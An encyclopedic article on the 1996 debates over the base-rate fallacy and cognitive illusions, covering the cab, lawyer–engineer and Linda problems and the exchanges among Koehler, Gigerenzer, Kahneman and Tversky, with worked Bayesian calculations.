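# The 1996 debate on cognitive illusions and the base-rate fallacy

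## The experiments and the criticism that led to the debate

The 1996 debate on cognitive illusions was a dispute among psychologists about how well people reason with probabilities. Starting in the early 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky collected problems that most people answer in ways that seem to break the rules of probability. They traced the errors to a few mental shortcuts, or heuristics, and their research became known as the heuristics-and-biases programme. Psychologists called these errors "cognitive illusions" because they thought that the errors, like optical illusions, came from normal mental processes.

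Critics challenged this work in two exchanges in 1996. In *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Koehler (1996) argued in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* that psychologists had been "oversold" on the base-rate fallacy, the best known of the errors. In *Psychological Review*, Kahneman and Tversky replied to Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist who had argued for years that most of the supposed errors were not errors, and he responded. A few short word problems came up repeatedly in both exchanges.

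### The cab problem and Bayes' rule

A base rate is how common an outcome or category is in a population. Individuating information is evidence about a particular case, such as a personality sketch or a witness's report. According to *Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix* (2021), Kahneman and Tversky introduced the cab problem, in which people have to combine a base rate with individuating information.

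A city has two cab companies. Green runs 85% of the cabs and Blue runs 15%. One night a cab hits someone and drives off, and a witness says it was Blue. The court tests the witness in similar visibility, on a sample with equal numbers of Blue and Green cabs, and finds that he names the colour correctly 80% of the time. How probable is it that the cab was Blue?

Bayes' rule gives the standard answer. The witness can come to say "Blue" in two ways. The cab may be Blue and the witness right, which has a probability of 0.15 × 0.80, or 0.12. Or the cab may be Green and the witness wrong, which has a probability of 0.85 × 0.20, or 0.17. Together the two make 0.29. The probability that the cab was Blue, given what the witness said, is the first as a share of the total:

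0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 41%

So the cab was more likely Green than Blue, even though the witness was fairly reliable. There are so many Green cabs that his occasional mistakes about them outnumber his correct reports of Blue ones.

Bayes' rule can also be written in terms of odds, which makes the next experiment easier to follow. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here the odds before the evidence are 15 to 85. The witness says "Blue" four times as often for a Blue cab as for a Green one (80% against 20%), so the likelihood ratio is 4. The odds after the evidence are therefore 60 to 85, which is again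 a probability of 41%.

The usual answer is about 80%, not 41%, as Harnad (1996), the editor of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, told a student in an email on the base-rate fallacy. That figure is the witness's accuracy. It would be correct if the two companies had equal numbers of cabs, so anyone who gives it has in effect ignored the information about the fleets.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, Bar-Hillel (1980) defined the fallacy as a tendency to ignore base rates in favour of other information instead of integrating the two. Other authors use the phrase more loosely, for giving a known base rate less weight than Bayes' rule requires. Someone who answers 60% to the cab problem has used the base rate, but too little, which is a fallacy only under the looser definition. Much of the 1996 debate was about whether the evidence showed that people ignore base rates or only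 underweight them.

### Lawyers and engineers

The most famous evidence came from an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*. They told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and had written a short description of each. They told another 86 people the same story, but with 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then received the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the hundred. Half of each group judged the probability that each man was an engineer, and the other half judged the probability that he was a lawyer. This made no difference, and the experimenters pooled the answers. The instructions promised a bonus for estimates close to those of a panel of experts.

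One description was of Jack, a married man of 45 with four children. He is conservative and careful, has no interest in politics, and spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles, so he sounds like an engineer. Another was of Dick, a man of 30 with high ability and motivation whose colleagues like him. Kahneman and Tversky wrote Dick's description to give no information about his profession.

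The design has a neat feature. To work out the correct probability for Jack one would need to know how much better his description fits engineers than lawyers, and nobody knows that. But the two groups read the same description, so whatever the likelihood ratio is, it is the same for both, and it cancels when one group's odds are divided by the other's. All that remains is the ratio of the starting odds:

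(70/30) / (30/70) = (70/30)² ≈ 5.44

Bayes' rule requires the odds that a man is an engineer to be about 5.4 times as high in the group told there were 70 engineers as in the group told there were 30, however informative his description is. If the group told there were 30 gives a man a 50% chance of being an engineer, the other group should give him about 84%.

The judgments differed far less between the groups than the base rates required. Averaged over the five descriptions, they were 50% in the group told of 30 engineers and 55% in the group told of 70. If these averages are treated as judgments of a single description, their odds differ by a factor of about 1.2. The median judgment for Dick was 50% in both groups, although his description said nothing about his profession and should have left people at 30% and 70%. The participants did understand the base rates, since their median answers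 were exactly 30% and 70% when they were asked about a man with no description. But they largely ignored the base rates once they had a character sketch, even an uninformative one.

In Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 experiment, people ignored most of the base rate, but not all of it. The difference between the two groups' probability judgments, 50% and 55%, was small but statistically significant (p < .01), and Kahneman and Tversky reported it as such. Their wording was careful in places. They wrote that the base rate had a "minimal effect" and that people "largely ignored" it. Kahneman and Tversky (1972) had likewise written of "little or no regard" for prior probability in the October 1972 research bulletin that first set out the work. *Judgment under Uncertainty*, their widely read 1974 summary in *Science*, was less qualified and said that the two groups had produced "essentially the same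 probability judgments". A reader who knew only the summary could fairly conclude that the base rate had made no difference, but the claim that people ignore base rates is much stronger than the 1973 data support.

### Representativeness and the Linda problem

Kahneman and Tversky used representativeness to explain why a sketch like Dick's would lead people to neglect the base rate. They proposed that people judge how probable something is by how well it matches a type or model. Jack matches the popular picture of an engineer equally well whether the group includes 30 engineers or 70. If people judge the probability by this match, the proportion of engineers should have little effect on their answers.

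They had direct evidence for this from another study in the 1973 article. It used a personality sketch of a graduate student, Tom W., that described him as intelligent, orderly, rather dull and unsympathetic to other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group, 114 graduate students of psychology, ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying them. A third estimated what share of American graduate students each field had. The likelihood rankings correlated almost perfectly with the similarity rankings (.97) and negatively with the estimated base rates (−.65). More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education, although the third group's estimates put about three times as many students there. The psychology students also had little faith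 in the sketch. They were told it came from projective personality tests, and they expected predictions based on such tests to pick the right field only 23% of the time.

The negative correlation is limited evidence because Tom's sketch happens to fit small fields. When Kahneman and Tversky repeated the study with sketches of five schoolboys, the correlation between likelihood and base rate ranged from −.35 to .62, depending on whether the field that suited the boy was rare or common. The correlation between likelihood and similarity stayed high throughout, which is better evidence for their account.

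Tversky and Kahneman gave the fullest definition of representativeness ten years later, in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described it as a judgment of how closely an outcome fits a model, such as how closely a sample fits its population or an act fits the character of the person who did it. This judgment often depends on similarity, but it can also reflect beliefs about causes. An act cannot resemble a person, for example, but we may think it representative of someone because we believe he is disposed to do it. A more representative outcome is not always a more frequent one. In one group of students, 65% said that being divorced more than four times was more representative of a Hollywood actress than voting Democratic, but 83% of another group said that more Hollywood actresses vote Democratic than have been divorced more than four times.

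If representativeness and frequency can differ like this, then judging by representativeness should lead people to break even the simplest laws of probability. Tversky and Kahneman chose to test this with the conjunction rule, by which "A and B" cannot be more probable than "A" alone (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)), because every case in which both are true is also a case in which A is true. The rule holds however A and B are related, and applying it requires no base rates or likelihood ratios.

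Tversky and Kahneman's best-known test case describes a fictional woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The researchers asked participants whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

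- "Linda is a bank teller."
- "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement."

Of 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia, 85% chose the second statement, that Linda is a feminist bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so by the conjunction rule the second statement cannot be more probable than the first. But it matches Linda better. When a separate group ranked the statements by how closely she resembled the typical member of each class, 85% ranked feminist bank teller above bank teller.

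### Gigerenzer's challenge

By the end of the 1980s these findings had spread from psychology into law, economics, medicine and management. Social psychologists had taken them up enthusiastically, and Gigerenzer (1991) attacked the findings in a yearbook of social psychology, in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*. He quoted Bar-Hillel's statement that the reality and generality of the base-rate fallacy were "matters of established fact", and tried to show that neither was established.

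Gigerenzer's thesis has two parts. The first is that most of the so-called errors do not violate probability theory, because there is no single theory for them to violate. Many statisticians are frequentists, who hold that a probability is a relative frequency in a long run of cases. For them, probability theory does not apply to a single event, such as Linda being a bank teller, so a person who ranks the two statements the "wrong" way round has broken none of its rules. He conceded that the answer does violate some other theories, including the Bayesian one. He objected that Kahneman and Tversky had presented one narrow view of probability to their readers as the only one.

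The second part of Gigerenzer's criticism is empirical. If people draw the same distinctions as statisticians, such as the one between a single event and a frequency, they should answer problems that preserve those distinctions differently from problems that blur them. Gigerenzer claimed that they do, and that experimenters can make apparently stable illusions "disappear, reappear, or even invert" by rewording the problems. He applied this argument to base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy and overconfidence, the finding that people who say they are 90% sure of their answers are right less than 90% of the time.

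The two claims support each other less than the chapter suggests. If people did far better when a question asked for a count of cases, we would learn something important about how the mind handles numbers, but the 85% who preferred the feminist bank teller might still have been wrong about the question they were asked. The frequentist objection to single-event probabilities would also stand even if rewording changed nobody's answer. A defender of the heuristics-and-biases programme could therefore accept one claim and reject the other.

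### The two exchanges of 1996

Jonathan J. Koehler, who taught at the business school of the University of Texas at Austin, published his criticism separately. (He is easily confused with Derek J. Koehler, who wrote a 1994 paper on subjective probability with Tversky and had a different part in this history.) A short version of his argument appeared in 1993 in *Psycoloquy*, an electronic journal that published commentaries on its articles. At least six commentaries on Koehler's article appeared in 1993 and 1994. Harnad recommended the article to his student as "shorter and easier" than what followed.

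Koehler's full article came out in March 1996 in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which sends articles to specialists before publication and prints their comments alongside. The contents page lists 29 commentaries, followed by Koehler's response (Behavioral and Brain Sciences, 1996). The commentators included psychologists, philosophers, and researchers in law, medicine and accounting. Gigerenzer contributed a commentary, but Kahneman and Tversky did not.

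*On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* was a reply to Gigerenzer, whose 1991 chapter was by then one of several pieces making similar arguments. People on the other side of the debate already knew about the reply. The reference list for the Koehler debate, reproduced with Levi's *Fallacy and controversy about base rates* (1996), gives it as "in press" and notes that Koehler cited it in his response. Gigerenzer's answer, *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996), reached *Psychological Review* in September 1995 and was accepted in January 1996, two months before Koehler's article was published. The exchanges were therefore written at the same time, although they appeared one after the other.

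*Psychological Review* printed the two papers together in its third issue of 1996, each with a postscript responding to the other side. Tversky had died on June 2, at 59, shortly before the issue appeared.

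## Koehler's case that the base-rate fallacy was oversold, and his critics

Koehler gave three reasons for calling the fallacy oversold. First, people in the experiments almost always used base rates, though how much depended on the task. Second, few problems fitted Bayes' rule well enough for a departure from it to count as a mistake. Third, experimenters gave people exact and certain base rates, while real-world base rates are ambiguous, unreliable and unstable. These complaints are largely independent, and several commentators accepted one while rejecting another.

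### What makes people use base rates

The belief that Koehler attacked was common. In June 1996, three months after his article appeared, Harnad still told his student that people "tend to ignore the population base rate".

Koehler argued that people give a base rate more weight when they have learned it implicitly, when they can think of it as a frequency, and when it is reliable and more informative than the evidence about the case. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found that people pay more attention to a base rate that suggests a cause, such as each cab company's share of accidents, than to one that gives only each company's share of the cabs.

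The wording of the instructions matters too. Schwarz, Strack and colleagues (1987), in *Base-rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation*, analysed the instructions of the lawyer–engineer experiment as one side of a conversation. Listeners normally assume that whatever a speaker tells them is relevant. Kahneman and Tversky had told participants that psychologists wrote the descriptions, and had promised a bonus for matching experts, whom they called highly accurate. Participants could reasonably suppose that these experts were psychologists too, and that the experimenter wanted judgements based on personality. Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a social context*, pointed out that researchers who standardise their instructions cannot clear up misunderstandings as people do in ordinary talk, so participants rely even more on the usual rules of conversation.

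To test this idea, Schwarz and colleagues gave 44 students at an open day in Heidelberg a description of a man drawn from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told some students that a psychologist or researcher had written the description, and others that a computer had picked its sentences at random from a file, so nobody had chosen them to be informative. The students relied on the description less when it came from the computer. Schwarz and colleagues also found that people relied on it less when the instructions named statisticians as the experts, and when the base rate changed from one judgment to the next while the description did not. They cite a similar result by Zukier and Pepitone, who in 1984 told some participants to use their "sensitivity, and empathy" and others to judge like "a scientist analyzing data". Those told to judge like a scientist relied less on the description.

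The order of information can also matter. Krosnick, Li and Lehman reported in 1990 that base rates influenced lawyer–engineer judgments more when they came after the description. Bar-Hillel had found that order did not explain base-rate neglect in problems more like the cab problem.

The conversational account explains some of the neglect, but not why the two groups gave such similar answers. If trust in the experimenter led participants to read too much into Dick's description, it should have done so equally in both groups, and their odds should still have differed by the required factor of 5.4. Schwarz and colleagues therefore need the stronger claim that participants thought they were supposed to judge from the description alone. But the experimenter had also told them how many engineers and lawyers there were, and by the same rule of conversation they should have assumed that this was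 relevant too. Every student in the Heidelberg experiment had the same base rate, so it shows that people can trust a description less, but not whether they respond to a change in the base rate.

### Ignored, used or underused

Michael Birnbaum, a psychologist at California State University, Fullerton, did vary the base rate. In a web experiment described in his textbook chapter *Bayesian Inference and Human Inference* (2016), each person judged many versions of the cab problem. Blue cabs had 15%, 30%, 70% or 85% of the night-time accidents, and there was either no witness or one who was right 60% or 80% of the time. With the more accurate witness, the mean judgments at base rates of 15% and 85% were as follows:

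| Blue share of accidents | Witness says | Probability of Blue by Bayes' rule | Mean judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | "Green" | 4% | 32% |
| 15% | "Blue" | 41% | 53% |
| 85% | "Green" | 59% | 48% |
| 85% | "Blue" | 96% | 78% |

Whatever the witness said, people thought Blue more likely when the base rate was higher, so they were using the base rate, but much less than Bayes' rule requires. Because the rule multiplies odds, one can measure how much people used a piece of evidence by dividing the shift it produced in their log odds by the shift it should have produced. By this measure, the mean judgments reflect between a fifth and a third of the base rate and between a third and a half of the witness's evidence. People underused both, and the base rate more. The same calculation for Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 averages of 50% and 55% gives about an eighth for the base rate.

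Birnbaum's explanation is that people average the information instead of multiplying odds. Each piece of evidence suggests a probability and has a weight, and the judgment is the weighted mean:

judgment = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂) / (w₀ + w₁ + w₂)

Here s₀ is the person's initial impression, s₁ is the value implied by the base rate, s₂ is the value implied by the witness's testimony, and the w's are their weights. In the last row of the table, the base rate and the witness both favour Blue. Under Bayes' rule they reinforce each other and give 96%, which is higher than either alone. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, and people said 78%. Averaging also explains why the base rate had more effect when there was no witness, because removing one weight makes the others count for more. The averaging formula fitted the data far better than Bayes' rule did. Part of that advantage came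 from weights that Birnbaum adjusted to the data, but a version of Bayes' rule with adjustable probabilities also fitted much worse than averaging.

These results probably show people's use of base rates at its best. Participants who saw the base rate change from problem to problem could guess that it was supposed to matter, and the base rates were shares of accidents, the causal kind that people use more readily. Birnbaum notes that he and Barbara Mellers got quite different results in 1983 when separate groups each judged one version of a problem than when a single group judged every version. Kahneman and Tversky's design had the opposite bias, since their participants read five descriptions but only one base rate. Neither design gives a neutral measure of how much people use base rates.

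Gideon Keren and Lambert Thijs thought that the controversy came down to whether the glass was half full or half empty. That is a fair description of the data, but saying that base rates are "almost always used" does not distinguish between giving them a little weight and giving them much more. Thomsen and Borgida (1996), in *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?*, found Koehler's critique persuasive but thought that he might have overstated it. They also wanted to keep laboratory experiments and to keep Bayes' rule as a standard, though he seemed ready to give up both.

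Brian Gibbs suggested that careful people could read the same results so differently because they started from different null hypotheses. A null hypothesis is the assumption that an experiment's data may force the researcher to reject. If it is that people follow Bayes' rule, averages of 50% and 55% refute it, and the researcher reports that people neglect base rates. If it is that people ignore base rates, the same averages refute it, because the difference between them was statistically significant, and the researcher reports that people use base rates. Koehler (1997), in *A farewell to normative null hypothesis testing in base rate research*, agreed with Gibbs but argued that the Bayesian null hypothesis was no longer appropriate. By then, though, the claim that people ignore base rates entirely was just as easy to refute. Koehler's reply to the first commentators, *Issues for the next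 generation of base rate research* (1996), more usefully proposed studying the conditions under which people give base rates more or less weight. He reported that the commentators agreed with him that no simple conclusion about a general fallacy was appropriate.

### Problems without a single right answer

Koehler's normative objection was to using Bayes' rule mechanically as the standard when nobody had checked its assumptions or asked what the participants were assuming and trying to achieve. A juror in the cab case, for example, might deliberately ignore the fleet sizes because it seemed unfair to hold the size of Green's fleet against the company. That would be a good reason for a verdict, but the experimenters asked for a probability.

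A more damaging objection, which Birnbaum raised in 1983, is that the standard solution assumes the witness was as accurate on the night of the accident as in the court's test. Half the cabs in the test were Blue, but only 15% of those on the street are. A witness who knows this and wants to make as few mistakes as possible should need a stronger impression of blue before he says "Blue", so his 80% accuracy in the test no longer applies.

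An illustration shows how much this could change the answer. Suppose that each cab gives the witness an impression of blueness, and that the impressions from Blue cabs and from Green cabs follow two normal curves with the same spread. A witness who sets his cut-off midway between the curves gets 80% of each colour right if their centres are 1.68 standard deviations apart. On the street he makes the fewest mistakes if he says "Blue" only when his impression is at least 85/15, or about 5.7, times as likely to come from a Blue cab as from a Green one. This moves his cut-off about one standard deviation towards the blue end. He now says "Blue" for only 43% of Blue cabs, but also for only 3% of Green ones, and his overall accuracy on the street rises from 80% to 89%. If this witness says "Blue", the probability that he is right is

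(0.15 × 0.425) / (0.15 × 0.425 + 0.85 × 0.031) ≈ 71%

The standard answer was 41%. The new answer is much closer to the 80% that most people give, although nothing suggests that they reach their answer this way.

The assumption about the witness also changes how much people should use the base rate. If he adjusts in the same way in a city where 85% of the cabs are Blue, his "Blue" makes the probability 91%. Raising the base rate from 15% to 85% should then raise the answer by 20 percentage points, from 71% to 91%. If he instead ignores how common Blue cabs are, as is usually assumed, the answer should rise by 55 points, from 41% to 96%. Birnbaum's web participants raised theirs by 25 points, from 53% to 78%. If the witness does adjust, they responded to the base rate by about the right amount, and their main mistake was to give his testimony too little weight. This illustration depends on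 the normal curves and on a witness who knows the fleets and cares only about his total number of mistakes, but those assumptions are no stranger than the usual one.

The objection that a problem has no Bayesian solution weakens the cab problem, which looks exact, more than it weakens the lawyer–engineer experiment. Ferreira, Assunção and Seruti (2023), in *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias*, write that the lawyer–engineer problem has no such solution because it typically sets a numerical base rate against a qualitative stereotype. They are right that there is no correct answer for one participant, but Kahneman and Tversky's comparison of two groups does not need one.

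Two commentators doubted that the term "base rate" was clear enough to support a fallacy. McCauley (1996), in *First things first*, argued that in Bayesian terms a base rate differs from individuating information only in coming first. He is right about the arithmetic. Multiplying odds gives the same result in any order, so one could start with the witness and treat the fleets as the new evidence. This is a good objection to the name, but anyone who underuses one of two stated facts has still made a mistake. Connolly's objection (1996), in *Are base rates a natural category of information?*, is harder to answer. In the experiments, participants receive information already sorted into a base rate and evidence about the case, and they judge in two steps. If real situations seldom come sorted like this, the fallacy may be undefined outside the laboratory.

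### Base rates outside the laboratory

Real base rates are hard to use, first because one must choose a reference class, the group from which the base rate is taken, and Bayes' rule does not specify which one. Gigerenzer, in *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?*, describes driving to an American consulate for a compulsory HIV test and wondering how likely he was to have the virus if the result was positive. About 0.02% of German men had it, which made the probability about 4%. But he belonged to many other groups, with different base rates. If he had chosen a group with a base rate ten times as high, the probability after the same test would have been 28%.

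The philosopher Isaac Levi raised the possibility that in some cases a person should not have a single probability. Suppose we know that Blue runs 15% of the city's cabs, but know only that between 10% and 50% of the cabs near the accident that night were Blue. With the standard witness, who is right 80% of the time, the probability that the cab was Blue is then anywhere from 31% to 80%. Someone who answers 80% is assuming that half the cabs near the accident were Blue, which is extreme but possible.

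In his commentary, David Funder complained that experimenters treated their base rates as true by definition. He wrote that the information about the 30 engineers and 70 lawyers "might as well come from God". If a base rate cannot be wrong, using it can only help. Funder contrasted this with research on stereotypes, which are also beliefs about how common something is in a group. Psychologists who studied stereotypes criticised people for applying them to individuals, while those who studied base rates criticised people for not applying base rates to individuals. Funder argued that people should use such beliefs only when they are accurate, so researchers had to find out how accurate they were.

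Even an accurate base rate may be of no use. Koehler said that people could ignore base rates "with impunity" in some situations, such as those with redundant information. Suppose that 80% of the houses in a valley are damp and 20% of those on the hill above it, and that in both places 90% of damp houses have mould and 10% of dry ones do. The base rate of mould is then 74% in the valley and 26% on the hill. A surveyor who finds that a house is damp can ignore its location and correctly estimate a 90% chance of mould, because location affects mould only through damp. If instead 92% of damp houses in the valley had mould and 88% of those on the hill, the 90% estimate would be off by only two percentage points.

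A surveyor who applied Bayes' rule carelessly would do worse. If there are as many houses on the hill as in the valley, then over the whole area damp is nine times as common in houses with mould as in houses without it. Multiplying each place's odds of mould by nine gives a damp house a 96% chance of mould in the valley and 76% on the hill, when the true figure is 90% in both. Bayes' rule gives the right answer if the surveyor uses a separate likelihood ratio for each place, about 3 in the valley and 26 on the hill. That one ratio fits both places is the kind of unchecked assumption Koehler had in mind. The example does not excuse the answers to the lawyer–engineer problem, in which Dick's description contained no information that could replace the base rate.

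Koehler also complained that psychologists had not considered how people use, or should use, base rates that change over time, a question Dunwoody (2000) later took up in a doctoral thesis. Koehler's remedy was more ecologically valid research, in conditions closer to those in which people make such judgments. Schwarz and colleagues cite Funder's distinction between errors and mistakes, which supports this. An "error" is a departure from the standard in a laboratory task, and it shows that people make a "mistake" in the real world only if the same way of thinking leads them to wrong judgments there.

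Many of the commentators agreed with Koehler's aim but did not want to give up laboratory work for it. Robyn Dawes defended such work by arguing that experiments are meant to compare hypotheses and need not resemble everyday life to do so. McLeod and Watt (1996), in *How are base rates used?*, accepted that people use base rates to some degree in laboratories and in everyday life, but thought that only tightly controlled experiments could show how they do it and how groups differ. The results on instructions and averaging, which psychologists obtained by changing one feature of an artificial task at a time, support McLeod and Watt's view. Koehler conceded in his 1996 reply that ecological validity matters less to people interested only in psychological processes. He also observed that the philosophers and ecologists among the commentators had judged people's reasoning less harshly than the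 psychologists had.

Koehler responded similarly in 1997 to Laura Macchi, who had argued that the texts of the traditional problems were ambiguous. He wanted experiments to separate the effect of making a problem clearer from the effect of presenting it differently. But he criticised another commentator, Adam Goodie, for being reluctant to move research into the field.

Robert Hamm argued that physicians do neglect base rates and that it matters, an objection that better experiments would not answer. In an example from Birnbaum's chapter, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test detects 99.5% of cases and gives a false alarm for 0.5% of healthy people. Only about one in six people who test positive is ill, so a doctor who mistook the test's accuracy for the probability of disease would frighten, and perhaps treat, five healthy people for each sick one. If the doctor tests only patients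 with symptoms, a positive result is more likely to be right, because the disease is more common among them than in the population. Koehler wanted to settle such questions with studies that used real-world standards of performance. For Hamm's physicians, that would mean comparing their diagnoses with what their patients turned out to have.

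## Whether the errors disappear when people judge frequencies

Gigerenzer thought that people fail problems like the disease test largely because experimenters state them in percentages. His own HIV test is an example. Besides the base rate of 0.02%, he knew that the test caught 99% of infections and gave a false alarm for 0.5% of uninfected men. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a man who tests positive has the virus is

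(0.0002 × 0.99) / (0.0002 × 0.99 + 0.9998 × 0.005) ≈ 4%

Gigerenzer was driving and could not work this out on paper, so he imagined 10,000 men. Two of them have the virus, and both will almost certainly test positive. About 50 of the other 9,998 will also test positive. So 2 of the roughly 52 men who test positive have the virus, which is again about 4%.

### Why counts are easier

The second calculation needs only two numbers. If *a* men test positive and have the virus, and *b* men test positive without having it, the answer is *a* / (*a* + *b*). The base rate does not appear separately because the counts already reflect it. Few men have the virus, so *a* is small. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies.

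In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) argued that people originally learned about risks by counting cases. They imagined a physician in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 people in her life. Of the 10 who had a certain disease, 8 showed a symptom, as did 95 of the 990 without the disease. When a new patient has the symptom, she needs to remember only the 8 and the 95 to see that 8 in 103 such patients are ill. She can forget how common the disease is without making a mistake. They assumed that the mind evolved to work with counts, since percentages are a recent invention.

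This works only if the physician counts people as he encounters them, without choosing how many infected and uninfected people to include. If researchers tested 1,000 infected men and 1,000 uninfected men for HIV, about 990 infected men and 5 uninfected ones would test positive. Anyone who relied on those counts would think a positive result is right more than 99% of the time.

To test their idea, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students at the University of Salzburg 15 problems, including the cab problem. They counted an answer as Bayesian only if the number was right and the student's written working showed a Bayesian method. Only 16% of answers passed when the problem gave the usual three probabilities, compared with 46% when it gave counts. A shorter version of each problem, with only two numbers to combine, raised these figures to 28% and 50%. In a second study, percentages of a group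 ("1% of women") helped no more than single-event probabilities. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had predicted this, because both require the same long calculation.

Cosmides and Tooby (1996), in *Are humans good intuitive statisticians after all?*, reported a larger effect. They used a problem that most of a group of staff and students at Harvard Medical School had got wrong. It asks how likely a person who tests positive is to have a disease that affects one person in 1,000, when the test has a false positive rate of 5%. The answer is about 2% if the test never misses a case. Only 12% of the Stanford students who read the original wording gave that answer, but 76% did when the problem used only counts. In a version that made students mark the cases on a grid of 100 squares, 92% were right. The original wording also left out how often the test detects the disease and did not explain what a false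 positive is, so the rise to 76% is not due to counts alone. But Cosmides and Tooby found that clearer wording without counts did not produce such high scores.

### Random drawing and learning from experience

Kahneman and Tversky took some of their counter-evidence from Gigerenzer's own work. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, had repeated the lawyer–engineer experiment with 97 students at the University of Constance. The participants in 1973 had only the experimenter's word that the descriptions came at random from the hundred, and anyone who doubted it had a good reason to ignore the base rate. Gigerenzer and colleagues gave about half of their students the same assurance. The others drew each description from an urn holding ten sheets, of which three or seven bore an E for engineer. (All the sheets in an urn carried the same description, so that everyone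 judged the same six men.)

Under Bayes' rule, the judgments of the two base-rate groups should have differed by about 28 percentage points on average. They differed by 9.8 points among students who had to trust that the drawing was random, and by 17.3 points among those who drew the descriptions themselves.

Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that the judgments of the students who drew still departed from Bayes' rule, by 6.5 to 15.5 points depending on the description. Gigerenzer and colleagues had reported that only one of the six departures was statistically significant. But each group had only about 25 students, so a real departure could easily have failed to reach significance, and all six were in the direction of base-rate neglect. One of the largest was for the uninformative description of Dick. The students gave him a 56% chance of being an engineer when three sheets in ten bore an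 E, and 73% when seven did. Under Bayes' rule, the difference should have been about 32 points rather than 18, yet Gigerenzer and colleagues wrote that base-rate neglect had "vanished" in his case.

Drawing the descriptions therefore removed a little under half of the error. The students still judged whether one particular man was an engineer, and they were not asked about frequencies. The experiment is good evidence that presentation matters, but it does not show that people reason better about frequencies than about single events.

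Gigerenzer and colleagues had more success with a question about football. They told students how many of its 34 games a German team had won in a season and what the half-time score was in one of them, then asked how likely the team was to have won that game. The answers were indistinguishable from Bayesian ones. But the students had to decide for themselves how strongly a half-time lead predicted a win, so their answers only had to follow a Bayesian pattern.

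Kahneman and Tversky thought a 1988 study by Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower, in which people learned base rates from experience, was more damaging. Over 250 trials, participants guessed from a patient's symptoms which of two diseases the patient had, and found out each time whether they were right. One disease was three times as common as the other. Afterwards the participants estimated how often patients with a particular symptom had the rare disease. If a symptom is three times as likely in a patient with the rare disease as in one with the common disease, the two ratios cancel, and half of the patients with the symptom have the rare disease. Someone who ignored the base rate would say three quarters. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that the participants had judged "with no regard for the base-rate frequencies of the diseases".

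Gigerenzer replied that Gluck and Bower had themselves described base-rate information as "not ignored, only underused". He added that David Shanks, who repeated and extended the study in 1991, had found no conclusive evidence of systematic neglect. Gigerenzer was right about the wording. Kahneman and Tversky had described underuse as complete neglect, as they had in their 1974 summary. But if the mind evolved to keep count of cases, people who have seen 250 cases should not underuse the base rate.

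Adam Goodie reviewed other research of this kind in 1997. He thought it plausible that medical students who failed a written problem would later make good diagnoses as doctors, because by then they would have seen the base rates for themselves. The evidence was mixed. Some experimenters found that people made substantial but incomplete use of base rates they had experienced, while Goodie and Edmund Fantino found that people neglected them considerably even after long experience. In other experiments, people who met a new and ambiguous combination of cues tended to predict the rarer outcome, the opposite of what the base rate suggests.

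### Conjunctions and the choice of design

Tversky and Kahneman themselves discovered in 1983 that asking for counts instead of percentages reduces conjunction errors. They asked people to estimate the results of a health survey of men in British Columbia. When they asked what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack, 65% of respondents gave a higher figure for the second. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each category, 25% made this error. In 1996 they complained that Gigerenzer had "essentially ignored" their discovery. Gigerenzer answered that he had cited it in every article of his that they listed, and that they had never mentioned it in about four pages of discussion in 1983.

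The heart-attack result does not support Gigerenzer's argument about single events. A percentage of the men in a survey is a frequency, so a frequentist has no objection to the question, but most people still broke the conjunction rule. So a change from single events to frequencies does not explain why people did better when they judged 100 men. The result agrees with Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's later finding that percentages of a group are as hard to work with as probabilities.

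In 1988, Klaus Fiedler posed the Linda problem in terms of counts, asking how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers and how many were both bank tellers and active in the feminist movement. According to Cosmides and Tooby's summary of his results, 70–80% of people broke the conjunction rule when they judged probabilities, but only 20–30% did when they judged counts.

Kahneman and Tversky thought asking for counts reduced errors mainly when people could compare the two categories. In one of their examples, people estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel end in "ing", and how many have *n* as their sixth letter. Every seven-letter word that ends in "ing" has *n* as its sixth letter, but the median estimates were 13.4 for "ing" words and 4.7 for words with *n* in sixth place.

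In 1996 they also reported a new version of the Linda problem, which asked about 1,000 women who fit her description. One group of 36 Stanford students estimated how many of the women were bank tellers and how many were bank tellers and active feminists, and 64% of them obeyed the conjunction rule. Another 33 students judged only the bank tellers, and 31 judged only the feminist bank tellers. (All three groups also estimated the number of high school teachers.) The median answer was "13–20" for bank tellers and "more than 50" for feminist bank tellers.

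The designs give different results because only students who see both categories can notice that one includes the other and adjust their answers. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people estimate frequencies by representativeness too, and correct the result when something reminds them that one group is part of the other. Gigerenzer objected that the students in separate groups had not contradicted themselves, and he took inconsistency to be the whole point of the conjunction fallacy. He also noticed that Kahneman and Tversky now said the same people had judged both kinds of word in the "ing" study, whereas Tversky and Derek Koehler had written in 1994 that different people had judged each kind.

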